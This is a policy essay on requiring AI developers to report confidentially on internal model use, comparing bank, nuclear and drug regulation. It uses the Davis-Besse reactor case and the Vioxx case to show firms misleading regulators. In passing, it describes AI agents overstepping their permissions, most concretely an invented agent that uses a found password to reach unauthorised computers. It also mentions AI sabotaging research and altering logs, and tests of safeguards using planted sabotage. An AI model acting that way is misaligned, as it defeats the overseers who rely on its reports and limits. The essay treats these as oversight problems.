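A requirement to file before granting a model new permissions would catch that change. Letting a model start experiments unprompted, or edit training code without human approval, is like raising the dose of the same drug. This trigger is the most closely tied to research automation, and it applies even to an old model. However, it would miss a much more capable model that inherited its predecessor's permissions. It would also miss a gradual decline in human review, because nobody would have granted the model a new permission.

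The best arrangement is probably a full filing before first internal use, followed by amendments for new permissions and for planned reductions in human review. Under the drug rules, amendments have no 30-day wait, but a review board must approve the change to the trial. AI research has no established equivalent of that board, so copying the drug rules exactly would leave a gap. An AI law could repeat the 30-day wait for a short list of permissions. For the most dangerous, such as letting a model change how its successors are trained without human review, it could require written authorisation, as the FDA does for emergency research.

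### Delay and the number of filings

Filing in advance could slow companies down and overload officials with paperwork, but the FDA's experience is fairly reassuring about the number of filings. In the 2013 fiscal year, its main drug centre received 1,410 new INDs and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. More than half of those held became active within a year. Manufacturing and quality problems were the most common reason for a hold, ahead of clinical problems and animal toxicology.

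The FDA also places holds on trials already under way. Bioprocess Online (2023) gives an average of 664 holds a year between 2017 and 2021, up from 557 a year between 2001 and 2016. These totals include holds on ongoing trials, so they cannot be compared directly with the 125. None of the figures measure whether the FDA stopped the right trials, and outsiders cannot easily judge this because holds are kept secret.

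An AI regulator would receive far fewer initial filings than the FDA does. If five developers each introduced one new internal model a month, it would get 60 filings a year, about 4% of the FDA's number in 2013. Each would probably be harder to assess, since the FDA has decades of experience with animal studies. Amendments could be much more numerous if every small change in a model's access required one, so the list of permissions would have to be short. If the agency were understaffed, the system would also fail without obvious signs, because unread filings would take effect on the thirtieth day just like those officials had examined and accepted.

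Delay is a more serious objection for AI than for drugs, which take years to develop. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it, and a 30-day wait would have taken up most of that time. A wait of 10 or 14 days might be a better compromise, with quicker clearance for minor variants of models the regulator had already reviewed.

The FDA now considers its own process too slow for some early trials. Its 2027 budget request proposes a faster, risk-based notification route, according to RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece that welcomes the idea. The agency reasons that the current process has helped push early research to China and Australia. AI developers could move work abroad more easily than drug companies can, since staff in California can use a model running in a foreign data centre. A filing rule would therefore have to cover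 a developer's use of its models wherever they ran.

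## The case that these models do not fit AI development

Sceptics argue that reporting works for banks, reactors and drugs because those fields have three things AI development lacks: agreed measures of risk, a licence that officials can withhold, and an event or product that regulators and companies can both recognise. A government that copied the reports without them might collect many documents but gain very little control.

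Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, think that a government builds up "regulatory debt" when it applies laws written for other industries to new technology. They compare this to "technical debt", the shortcuts that programmers take to meet a deadline and have to fix later. But they want Congress to create a new expert agency, so their complaint is about stretching old laws to cover AI. A new AI law could still copy the useful parts of those laws.

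### No agreed measure of risk

A bank examiner can start with the capital ratio, which compares a bank's own funds with its risk-weighted assets. Nuclear engineers have core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year of an accident that damages a reactor's core. People dispute the assumptions behind both numbers but agree on what the numbers mean and which direction is worse.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes AI risk modelling as "nascent" compared with practice in other dangerous industries. Nuclear engineers work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and forwards from each failure to its possible results. Researchers have started to adapt these methods to AI, mostly for cyberattacks, but they have no past cases of AI systems escaping human control from which to estimate how often that might happen.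 In aviation, a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but AI companies set their own thresholds and often leave out the safety margins that European guidance requires.

A company can always produce a risk score, even without a clear method behind it. One safety framework scores each hazard from 1 to 64, based on factors such as its likelihood and how easily people could detect it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 0% for precisely defining its method of modelling risk, because the framework did not make clear where the scores for those factors came from. Without that information, an official who received a score of 12 one quarter and 15 the next would learn almost nothing from the change.

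Better methods might not solve the problem. Drug trials produce side effects often enough for statisticians to estimate their frequency, but *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can even list all the relevant events for frontier AI. The estimated risk also depends on which event is chosen, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out. If each action by an AI agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, and a company's agents take five million independent actions a year, the chance of at least one harmful action that year is over 99%.

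Even the effect of AI on productivity is getting harder to measure. In a study that required developers to do some tasks without AI, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of them were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it, so the study probably underestimated how much AI helped. Bank regulators' 2026 guidance on managing the risks of banks' own models excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

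The best reply is that a company can report facts without putting a number on risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began requiring urgent notices in 1980, six years before it adopted numerical safety goals. A drug company does not have to calculate the probability that a volunteer will die before it files an investigational new drug application.

There are also plenty of facts to report. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and pick out four as promising for confidential reports to governments:

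- how far AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions;
- how often AI systems try to subvert the research, and how seriously;
- how the company divides its computing power between activities;
- what share of research spending goes to computing power instead of people.

None of these is reliable alone, but each can be used to correct the others. Officials would have good reason to worry if AI took part in more of the important decisions while defects in its work increased.

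Officials would still have to decide what level was too high. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither these measures nor those Anthropic and OpenAI already publish come with a limit. They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, many of whom doubted that anyone could define a useful limit. Regulators should therefore not reject reporting just because there is no agreed measure, though the lack of one would be a serious problem for anyone who has to act on the reports.

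### No licence to withhold

A bank needs a charter, a reactor needs an operating licence, and a drug trial cannot continue under a clinical hold. Because regulators can withhold these permissions or stop a trial, companies have a reason to answer their questions. In the United States, an AI developer generally needs no such permission to train a model or use it for research.

A badly written law could leave this gap open. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Kwon and Casper, examines the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025. The bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But it defines deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", and its ban on deployment without compliance applies only to that kind of access. If a company kept its best model for its own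 research, the government would have no release to block.

Fines may not be enough either. Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The lower figure is 1% of the $100 million in annual training spending that would bring a developer under ARI's blueprint.

Congress could answer this objection by creating a licence, as Wills proposes. Other penalties might work. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that rise with revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on releasing products until a company's internal use complies with the law. The ban seems the most promising, because developers need revenue from their public models to pay for the next ones.

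Politics may be less of an obstacle than it was. VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. But companies can support limits in general and still oppose the details.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, offers a different defence. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. On this view, reports are useful before a licence exists because they help legislators decide whether to create one. This is reasonable as long as the danger grows slowly enough for legislators to learn from the reports. If it doesn't, the sceptics are right that officials would need, from the start, the power to stop something.

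### Systems that never stop changing

Kwon and Casper trace many of the gaps in AI law to assumptions from product regulation: that a company finishes developing a product before using it, that the danger comes from customers' use, and that legal duties should begin when the product goes on sale. But an AI company can use a model for valuable research while still training it. Staff can train it further on the company's own code, connect it to other models and split it into several variants. Within two months, the model may be far more capable than the version they tested, even though each change looked minor.

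Kwon and Casper compared how three sets of rules and the Senate bill would handle such systems, as they stood in January 2026:

| Law or bill | Scope | Timing | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably covers most working internal systems, but courts have not tested this | New assessment when the company thinks a change has materially undermined its safety case | Mostly a high-level framework and serious incidents, if the model never goes on the market |
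| California's SB 53 | Covers internal use, but does not define "extensively", a key term | Quarterly summaries; the company decides which changes matter in between | Summaries without the underlying test data |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same undefined term; limited to models with a link to New York | Same as California | Summaries, plus a register of developers |
| Senate bill | Covers developers broadly, but can only block outside release | Treats deployment as a single event | Code, data and weights, if officials ask |

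Because the term is undefined, a company could describe months of daily use as an experiment. The timing rules are also weak. Where the company decides which changes are material, it can classify each of 50 small changes as immaterial.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing the duty on whether the company relies on a system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Officials would find these criteria hard to check from outside the company. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify and harder to evade, but a model that used little computing power could still be dangerous.

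The older regimes already have ways to deal with gradual change, such as operating limits for nuclear plants and the amendments that drug companies file. An AI inspector could track changes using the permission lists that Chan and colleagues propose, which set out what AI systems may do and how much human approval each action needs. Comparing June's list with May's would show what had changed, even if nobody could say when one model ended and the next began. Continuous change is therefore a strong argument against rules tied to a release, but a much weaker one against regular reports on how a company works.

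### Systems the regulator has never heard of

A regulator can demand documents only from a company that the law covers. Kwon and Casper describe how this becomes circular for internal AI. To tell whether the law applies, officials need facts such as a model's capabilities and how much computing power went into it, but they cannot demand those facts until they know that the law applies.

Little outside the company would alert officials to a new internal model, since a company can build one without customers, construction work or patients. Officials who don't know that the model exists can't use any power to demand its weights.

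Registration solves part of this problem. New York requires large developers to file a statement with its financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. The register identifies the companies but not their internal systems. Requiring developers to submit something like an investigational new drug application (IND) before they first use a system internally would identify the systems too. Frontier developers are few enough that officials could also ask each one for a list of its systems.

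A company could still leave a model off the list. Bodkin and colleagues argue that covert projects inside a company would struggle to get enough computing power without its managers noticing. This gives some reassurance about a rogue team hiding a project from management, but not about management hiding one from the government. Officials might then depend on an insider to report it. California protects some employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but legislators removed contractors from these protections, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in New York's law.

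### Reports that are out of date on arrival

AI may change faster than officials can read about it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup starting in April 2024. More recently, METR worked inside Anthropic and, according to a summary by Globaia, estimated that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. At twice the pace, a quarterly report would cover as much progress as used to take six months.

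Working practices can change even faster. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex, which said many researchers and engineers found their job "fundamentally different from what it was just two months ago". A report on how people supervised AI at the start of a quarter could be out of date by the end of it.

The number of reports could also overwhelm an agency. According to *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September 2026 in which agents did things nobody had asked for. If each episode needed its own report and each report took an official an hour, 20,000 reports would take ten officials about a year.

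More funding would partly answer this objection. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that works on AI testing, at least $84 million a year. Companies could also group minor episodes by type and report only serious episodes separately.

Confidential reporting does not help if officials read a report promptly but take six months to respond. A mandatory wait like the one for drug trials would give them time to respond, but as AI research got faster, developers would lose more progress with every ten days they waited.

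### Work that no employee has reviewed

Reporting rules depend on somebody in the company knowing what happened, and this is becoming less safe to assume. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's research and development. This means that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the result, which a person can do without understanding the work.

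Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck there. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, though private companies may work differently.

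If an AI system spoils a safety experiment and nobody notices, the company could send the regulator an honest report that is badly wrong. The threat of a fine would not help, because the company would not know it had anything to disclose. A nuclear-style reporting duty would not apply either, because it covers only information whose significance the company has recognised.

Companies can also struggle to explain the risks they do know about. METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

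Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly with "comprehension audits". An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and questions the people responsible for it. They must explain its design and behaviour without help from AI, but they need not know the root causes of a model's behaviour. If they cannot, work on that piece stops until they can. If one piece in ten would fail, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. A pilot would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's.

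No frontier developer has tried these audits yet, and staff might cram for them. Another option, from Chan and colleagues, is to instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled environment and count how often the company's safeguards catch it. If they caught 70 attempts out of 100, the regulator would know not to trust a report of zero sabotage. Real sabotage might be harder to spot than planted sabotage, so the safeguards could catch a smaller share of it.

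This is the sceptics' strongest argument against event reports, because somebody has to notice an event before anyone can report it. It is weaker against reports on the process, because a company can still report how much of its AI's work nobody has read.

### A regulator that is also a customer

Governments regulate AI and also buy it for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. An official who reads that a developer has lost track of its AI agents may hesitate to delay a model the military is waiting for. The developer, meanwhile, worries that a candid report might reach the people who award contracts. Secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether an official had held back or a report had been passed on. Governments also buy drugs and borrow through banks, but they rarely see a particular drug or loan as a way to stay ahead of a military rival.

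Nuclear power is the best precedent for separating regulation from the government's other roles in an industry. The Atomic Energy Commission used to promote nuclear power, regulate it and build nuclear weapons. Congress broke it up in 1974 and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate civilian reactors. The new commission does not license the Navy's reactors. An AI law could likewise send confidential reports to an agency that neither buys AI nor promotes the industry, and forbid that agency to share them with procurement officials.

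Current proposals would not create a separate agency. The FRONTIER Act would send reports to the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American business. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to advise both senior officials and the companies, which would give it influence but make it less independent. A separate agency could reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because it would still depend on the president for appointments and on Congress for money.

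### An invented case under four sets of rules

In an invented example, the share of experiments that a developer runs without human review rises from 20% to 60% over five weeks, by eight percentage points a week. The share rises because teams start more experiments than they have time to check, though nobody decides to reduce review. In the third week, an agent with permission to use one group of computers uses a password it found to start an experiment on a second group. The experiment does no harm, and an engineer stops it after 40 minutes in response to an alert from a monitor.

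Suppose an AI regulator had copied the rules for banks, British financial firms, nuclear plants or drug trials. The developer would have to report the following:

| Rules | Less human review | The agent's action | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervision | The figure, in the next regular return, if supervisors already collect it; otherwise when they ask | Details on request; the 36-hour deadline covers only serious breaches | The team assigned to the developer |
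| General duty | The trend, once the regulator would reasonably expect to know | Probably an early phone call, if it revealed a significant failure of controls | The developer's usual supervisor |
| Nuclear events | Nothing, unless the share breaks a binding limit; then a written report within 60 days | A notice within eight hours if it could have disabled an essential safeguard | A duty officer, and later usually the public |
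| Drug filings | An amendment before the developer departs from the plan it filed | No urgent report, because nobody suffered serious harm | A confidential file at the agency |

Bank supervisors would learn of the decline in review only if they had asked for the figure. Even then, they could learn of it late. If a quarterly return covered the period up to the end of the first week, it would show 28%. The next return would arrive 13 weeks later, nine weeks after the share had reached 60%.

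The general duty covers both events but does not specify when the first must be reported. A manager might reasonably think that 28% was not worth a phone call, think the same of 36% a week later, and never reach a point where calling was clearly required.

Under the nuclear rules, the duty to report would depend on whether someone had set a limit. If the limit were 50%, the developer would break it in the fourth week, but the written report might not arrive until the thirteenth. The agent's action might not have to be reported, because the rules excuse a single failure when a backup in the same system was working, and the developer could argue that the monitor was the backup.

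The drug rules could produce the earliest warning about human review, because the developer would have to file an amendment before going beyond its plan. But the developer would file one only if somebody decided to make a change, and in this case nobody did. The developer would be in breach from the first week and might not know it until an inspector compared its records with the plan. The agent's action would probably go unreported under these rules, although it could be the first sign of something worse.

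California's existing law might not do much better. The developer's next summary of risks from internal use could be up to three months away, and the law requires developers to report some categories of incident only if they cause actual harm, according to the California State Assembly analysis. To catch both events promptly, a regulator would need at least a filed limit on unreviewed work, a weekly count of that work, and a short deadline for reporting breaches of permissions, including harmless ones.

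### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that other industries' records, and the first AI incidents, can help to answer:

1. **Do firms report truthfully?** Supporters expect inspections and penalties to keep most reports honest. Sceptics expect companies to leave out whatever would slow them down, especially when no outsider could find it.
2. **Do regulators act on what they know?** If officials with full access to a bank's books still let it fail, better information about AI may not lead to better decisions.
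3. **Do secrets hold?** Developers will write cautious reports if they expect leaks, lawsuits or hackers to expose candid ones.
4. **Can reports cross borders?** A developer can do its research in one country on computers in another. Regulators who cannot share what they learn may each see only part of the risk.
5. **Can anyone define an AI incident?** A narrow definition would miss the agent that found the password, while a broad one could bring in tens of thousands of reports.

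## Do firms tell the truth when asked? The Davis-Besse reactor

In 2001 the NRC sent direct written questions about safety to FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, the Ohio reactor where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. Several of the company's answers were false. Criminal trials and government inquiries followed, so outsiders can compare what the company told the NRC with what its employees knew at the time.

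### Acid on the reactor lid

The reactor is a steel vessel full of very hot water under high pressure. Its lid, the vessel head, was made of carbon steel about six inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining on the inside. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles passed through the lid, most of them for the control rods that slow or stop the nuclear reaction. The water contains boric acid, which also helps control the reaction. The acid does not harm the stainless lining, but it can eat through carbon steel if it leaks out. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, explains that leaking water usually flashes into steam and leaves dry, harmless crystals. But if the acid stays wet, it can corrode steel by up to four inches a year.

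In early 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around reactor nozzles instead of along them. Pressure could shoot a nozzle with such a crack out of the reactor's lid, and cooling water would escape through the hole. On August 3 the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of all 69 American reactors with this type of lid. Operators of high-risk reactors had to describe their inspections of the past four years, what they had found and anything that had blocked the view. The NRC wanted the operators of the 12 most vulnerable reactors to inspect the nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait.

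FirstEnergy could inspect the nozzles only with the reactor shut down, and it wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for spring 2002. By mid-November, the operators of ten of the 12 reactors had inspected them or agreed to do so by the deadline, and the NRC had granted a 19-day extension for another, leaving only Davis-Besse unresolved.

### What FirstEnergy wrote and what its staff knew

FirstEnergy's engineers examined the lid every two years by pushing a camera through small holes around its edge, so they could not see the very top. In 1996 one of them, Prasoon Goyal, estimated that he had seen 50% or 60% of the lid. He suggested access doors, but the company never fitted them. In 1998 Goyal signed a report that an uneven layer of acid covered most of the lid. By 2000 the deposits blocked five of the 18 camera holes, and the cleaning crew was knocking off lumps with bars. Another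 engineer, Andrew Siemaszko, put a formal hold on restarting the plant until somebody dealt with the lid. David Geisen, an engineering manager, removed the hold, stating that the crew would clean off all the acid before the restart, but the crew did not remove it all.

In June 2001, Geisen approved an internal memo acknowledging that the deposits had impeded a detailed inspection in 2000. Three months later, in its first letter to the NRC, FirstEnergy wrote that the narrow gap above the lid "does not impede visual inspection". In *United States v. Geisen* (2010), a federal appeals court traced how staff wrote this letter. Siemaszko's first draft claimed that staff had inspected 95% of the nozzles in 2000. Goyal questioned the figure, so Siemaszko changed it to a "majority", and then to 90% when a contractor, Rodney Cook, asked what "majority" meant. Goyal thought the final letter misrepresented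 how thorough the inspections had been, but eventually signed its cover sheet.

The claims grew stronger after the NRC urged the company to shut down early. On a call in October, Geisen wrongly told the NRC that staff had inspected the whole lid. Two weeks later, FirstEnergy sent a table showing the condition of each nozzle at each inspection. An expert witness for the government later counted the nozzles on the inspection videotapes:

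| Inspection | Inspected or viewed, according to FirstEnergy | Visible on the tape | Visible well enough to meet the NRC's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 of 69 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 of 69 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 of 69 | 23 | 5 |

Part of the gap came from FirstEnergy's vague wording, which did not distinguish glimpsing a nozzle from inspecting it properly. But even if every nozzle glimpsed is counted as inspected, the company's figure for 2000 was nearly double the true one.

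The 1996 figure mattered most. FirstEnergy reasoned that if no nozzle was leaking in 1996, the oldest possible crack dated from May of that year. The company argued that a crack would need seven and a half years to become dangerous, so the plant could run safely until spring 2002. The argument depended on an inspection that had missed much of the lid, and Siemaszko, who compiled the table, had not seen the lid in 1996. An AI developer's safety case could fail in the same way if it based a careful calculation on a test that nobody had run properly.

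FirstEnergy also sent photographs that it called "representative", but they showed none of the larger piles of acid. In November, Geisen played parts of the tapes to NRC staff. One of them, Allen Hiser, testified that Geisen fast-forwarded through the 1996 tape and did not show the 2000 tape, explaining that it was even worse. Geisen testified that he had shown the entire 1996 tape. When Hiser reviewed the tapes during the investigation in 2002, he saw much more acid than the company had led him to expect.

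### The order the NRC did not issue

The company's letters had not convinced the NRC's staff. All six similar reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and by late November FirstEnergy itself estimated that between one and nine nozzles at Davis-Besse were leaking. The plant's technical specifications allowed no such leak. The staff drafted an order to shut the plant by December 31, the NRC's lawyers raised no objection, and on November 21 the agency's top manager sent the draft to the commissioners.

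A few days later, a senior NRC official called the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company and asked whether the company could do anything to make the order unnecessary. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on February 16, six weeks earlier than it had planned. Until then it would run the reactor slightly cooler and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling. NRC staff met on November 28 and voted twice. The first vote was on whether to accept the offer, and three people preferred to go ahead with the order. The second was only on whether a nozzle blowout or another serious safety problem was likely before February 16. Everyone thought neither was likely, and the NRC dropped the order. It kept no record of the meeting and took a year to write down its reasons.

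The NRC's internal watchdog, the Inspector General (2002), concluded in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Many staff had also wanted absolute proof of a leak, although the NRC could act whenever it lacked reasonable assurance that a plant was safe. GAO called this a Catch-22, because the NRC could get the proof only by shutting the plant down. Some officials had also worried that a shutdown order would lead to a court battle. But FirstEnergy's president told the Inspector General that the company would have shut the plant voluntarily before the deadline if the NRC had called and asked.

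The commissioners rejected most of this criticism. Their chairman replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that the staff had put safety first, that the bulletin had always allowed a justified delay, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. The commissioners accepted only that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's offer. GAO could not tell from the NRC's records whether cost had driven the decision.

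The commissioners' defence is reasonable about the cracks, but the NRC had also broken its own risk guidelines. It estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of cooling water, and a 1 in 370 chance that such an accident would damage the reactor core. Multiplied together, these add about 1 in 18,500 per year to the risk of core damage. The NRC would generally refuse a change to a plant's licence that added more than 1 in 100,000. Officials told GAO that the higher risk was acceptable because it would last only seven weeks. The true risk was greater still, because the NRC had left corrosion of the lid out of the calculation.

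### The hole in the lid

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on February 16, 2002, and found 24 cracks in five nozzles. In early March, one of the cracked nozzles moved during repairs, and workers found a hole beside it. The hole was about five inches long and four to five inches wide, and it went through all six inches of carbon steel. Only the stainless steel lining, at most three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back the water. The lining was not designed to withstand that pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

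In May 2004 the NRC estimated that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months, though it warned that the figures were very uncertain. FirstEnergy had originally planned to run the plant for another six weeks, which is close to the low end of that range. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

### Warnings the inspectors did not pursue

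The NRC's investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years. Resident inspectors were working at the plant throughout, and GAO lists several signs that they knew about:

- Unexplained leakage had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25. The NRC's limit was one gallon a minute, but the leak that made the hole was probably only 0.025.
- Staff had to clean acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Before that, the coolers had seldom needed it.
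- Acid clogged the filters of the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the filters also collected rust.

A FirstEnergy employee also recalled showing one inspector a report in 2000 with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember it, but said he would not have thought it significant at the time. Nobody had told the inspectors that such signs could mean the lid was corroding. The NRC also gave the plant less attention because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer, and it left a senior engineering post for Davis-Besse vacant for long periods. The NRC's Inspector General noted that the agency later acknowledged an "institutional failure" in its oversight during the 2000 refuelling stop (Bell, 2004, *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*).

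FirstEnergy's false statements, the inspectors' missed warnings and the NRC's concern about cost were separate failures, and the missed warnings probably did the most harm. Honest letters in the autumn of 2001 might have led to an inspection a few months sooner, and the inspection would have come seven weeks sooner if the NRC had ignored the cost. An inspector who understood the rust could have raised the alarm in the spring of 2000, almost two years before anyone found the hole. Even if AI developers reported honestly, a regulator would still need people who could recognise what strange results meant.

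### Penalties and trials

In April 2005 the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, then the largest fine in the agency's history. In January 2006 the Department of Justice announced an agreement to defer a criminal case against FirstEnergy's nuclear company (*Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million*, 2006). The company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. It agreed to pay $28 million, with more than $23 million going to fines and the rest to community projects.

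The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine* compared this sum with FirstEnergy's annual income of $878 million, and it was about 3% of that income. The two-year shutdown cost the company roughly $640 million, about 19 times as much as both penalties together. Other plant owners therefore had a much stronger financial reason to look for corrosion, which could lead to a long shutdown, than to be honest about it, since the fines were comparatively small.

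Prosecutors also charged Geisen, Cook and Siemaszko. In October 2007 a jury convicted Geisen on three counts and acquitted Cook. Geisen's sentence included four months of home confinement, three years of probation and a $7,500 fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Another jury convicted Siemaszko on three counts. Goyal and three other employees signed agreements that deferred their prosecution.

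Geisen accepted that the statements were false but denied knowing this when he made them. The trial judge called the evidence of his intent "a close case", and the appeals court upheld his convictions, with one judge partly dissenting. So many people had worked on the letters that prosecutors had trouble proving what any one of them knew. Reports from AI developers would also combine the work of several teams. A regulator could make responsibility clearer by requiring a named employee to check each important claim against the original records and vouch for it.

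### What could replace the inspection for AI?

FirstEnergy misled the NRC about Davis-Besse even though it was legally required to give complete and accurate information, NRC inspectors were on site, and it had videotapes that contradicted its claims. An AI regulator with weaker rules and no inspectors would have less reason to trust what firms told it. But Davis-Besse is a single case, discovered partly because a nozzle happened to move, and most operators of the high-risk reactors inspected them on time, so it doesn't show how often firms mislead their regulators.

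A later dispute suggests that regulators could inexpensively check a firm's reports against what it tells others. FirstEnergy had told the NRC that the hole took years to form. While seeking money from its insurer, it commissioned a study that concluded the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks. The NRC learned of the study in February 2007, and when it asked about the differences, FirstEnergy did not try to reconcile the two timelines. An AI regulator could compare a developer's confidential reports with what the developer tells investors, insurers and customers. For example, a company should not tell investors that AI now does most of its research while telling the regulator that people still closely direct that research.

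That would reveal contradictions but not which account was true. To find out, the regulator would need to select evidence itself, starting with the original logs. Suppose a developer reports that people reviewed 90% of the AI-written changes to its training code, when the real figure is 60%. An inspector who picked 50 changes at random would find, on average, 20 that nobody had reviewed, instead of the five implied by the developer's report. If the developer chose the 50, as FirstEnergy chose its photographs, the inspector might find none.

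Logs are easier to alter than a reactor's steel lid, and an AI model with enough access might alter them without the company knowing. The regulator could check some logs against outside records, such as a cloud provider's figures for the developer's use of computing power. It could also require developers to keep a dated copy of every model they use internally. Inspectors could then test the models themselves, including any versions without safety filters, instead of relying on the developer's description of how they behave.

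Inspecting an AI model would be easier than inspecting a reactor in one respect. The NRC could not examine the nozzles without stopping the plant, which is why cost became an issue. Inspectors could test a copy of an AI model while the developer kept using the original, so the regulator would have less reason to delay an inspection. Inspectors would still need time to follow up anything odd outside their test plan, since the inspection that led to the discovery of the hole at Davis-Besse was meant only to find cracked nozzles.

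## Do firms hand over unfavourable data? Vioxx and Avandia

FirstEnergy gave the NRC false answers. The drug companies Merck and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) had a reason to withhold or play down accurate results, which could hurt sales. A company in this position can keep the results to itself, send them to the FDA late, or send them in an analysis that makes them look harmless. Even if it sends everything promptly, the public may not find out, because the FDA keeps much of what it receives secret. Most of these problems occurred with Merck's painkiller Vioxx and GSK's diabetes drug Avandia. Lawsuits and a Senate investigation later uncovered internal documents, so outsiders can compare what the companies knew with what they reported.

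### Heart attacks missing from a journal article

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen can damage the stomach, and Merck wanted to show that Vioxx was gentler. Its VIGOR trial gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either 50 mg of Vioxx once a day or 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. Vioxx roughly halved serious damage to the digestive system, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, but heart attacks were more common among people taking it. The trial's investigators suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen had prevented heart attacks or Vioxx had caused them.

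The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published the results in November 2000, reporting 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and four in the naproxen group. The Vioxx group had actually had 20, and Merck had told the FDA about the other three in August. The FDA had a more complete count than prescribing doctors for six months, until it published its own review, with all 20, for a public meeting of outside advisers in February 2001.

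In December 2005 the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, wrote in *Expression of Concern* that the inaccuracies cast doubt on some of the article's conclusions. Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after the trial's planned cut-off date. ABC News' *Doctors Upset Over Latest Vioxx Revelation* quotes Merck's statement that it had disclosed the heart attacks to the FDA in 2000 and publicly in 2001. That disclosure is a good defence against the charge of hiding data from the regulator, but a weaker defence of the article, since few doctors read FDA briefing papers. The omission changed the result only modestly, from about five times as many heart attacks to a little over four. The theory that naproxen protected the heart probably reassured doctors more than the omission did. Berman (2021) used Merck's internal emails to examine what its scientists knew about the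 risk while the company was promoting the drug.

Another Vioxx trial, ADVANTAGE, shows how little an outside author may be able to check. The published article left out some of the deaths, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*. The article's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck had written the first draft and sent it to him for editing. "Basically, I went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me," he said. An outside evaluator who signs a report on an AI model could be in the same position if the developer chose which test results to share.

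### A label change and a withdrawal

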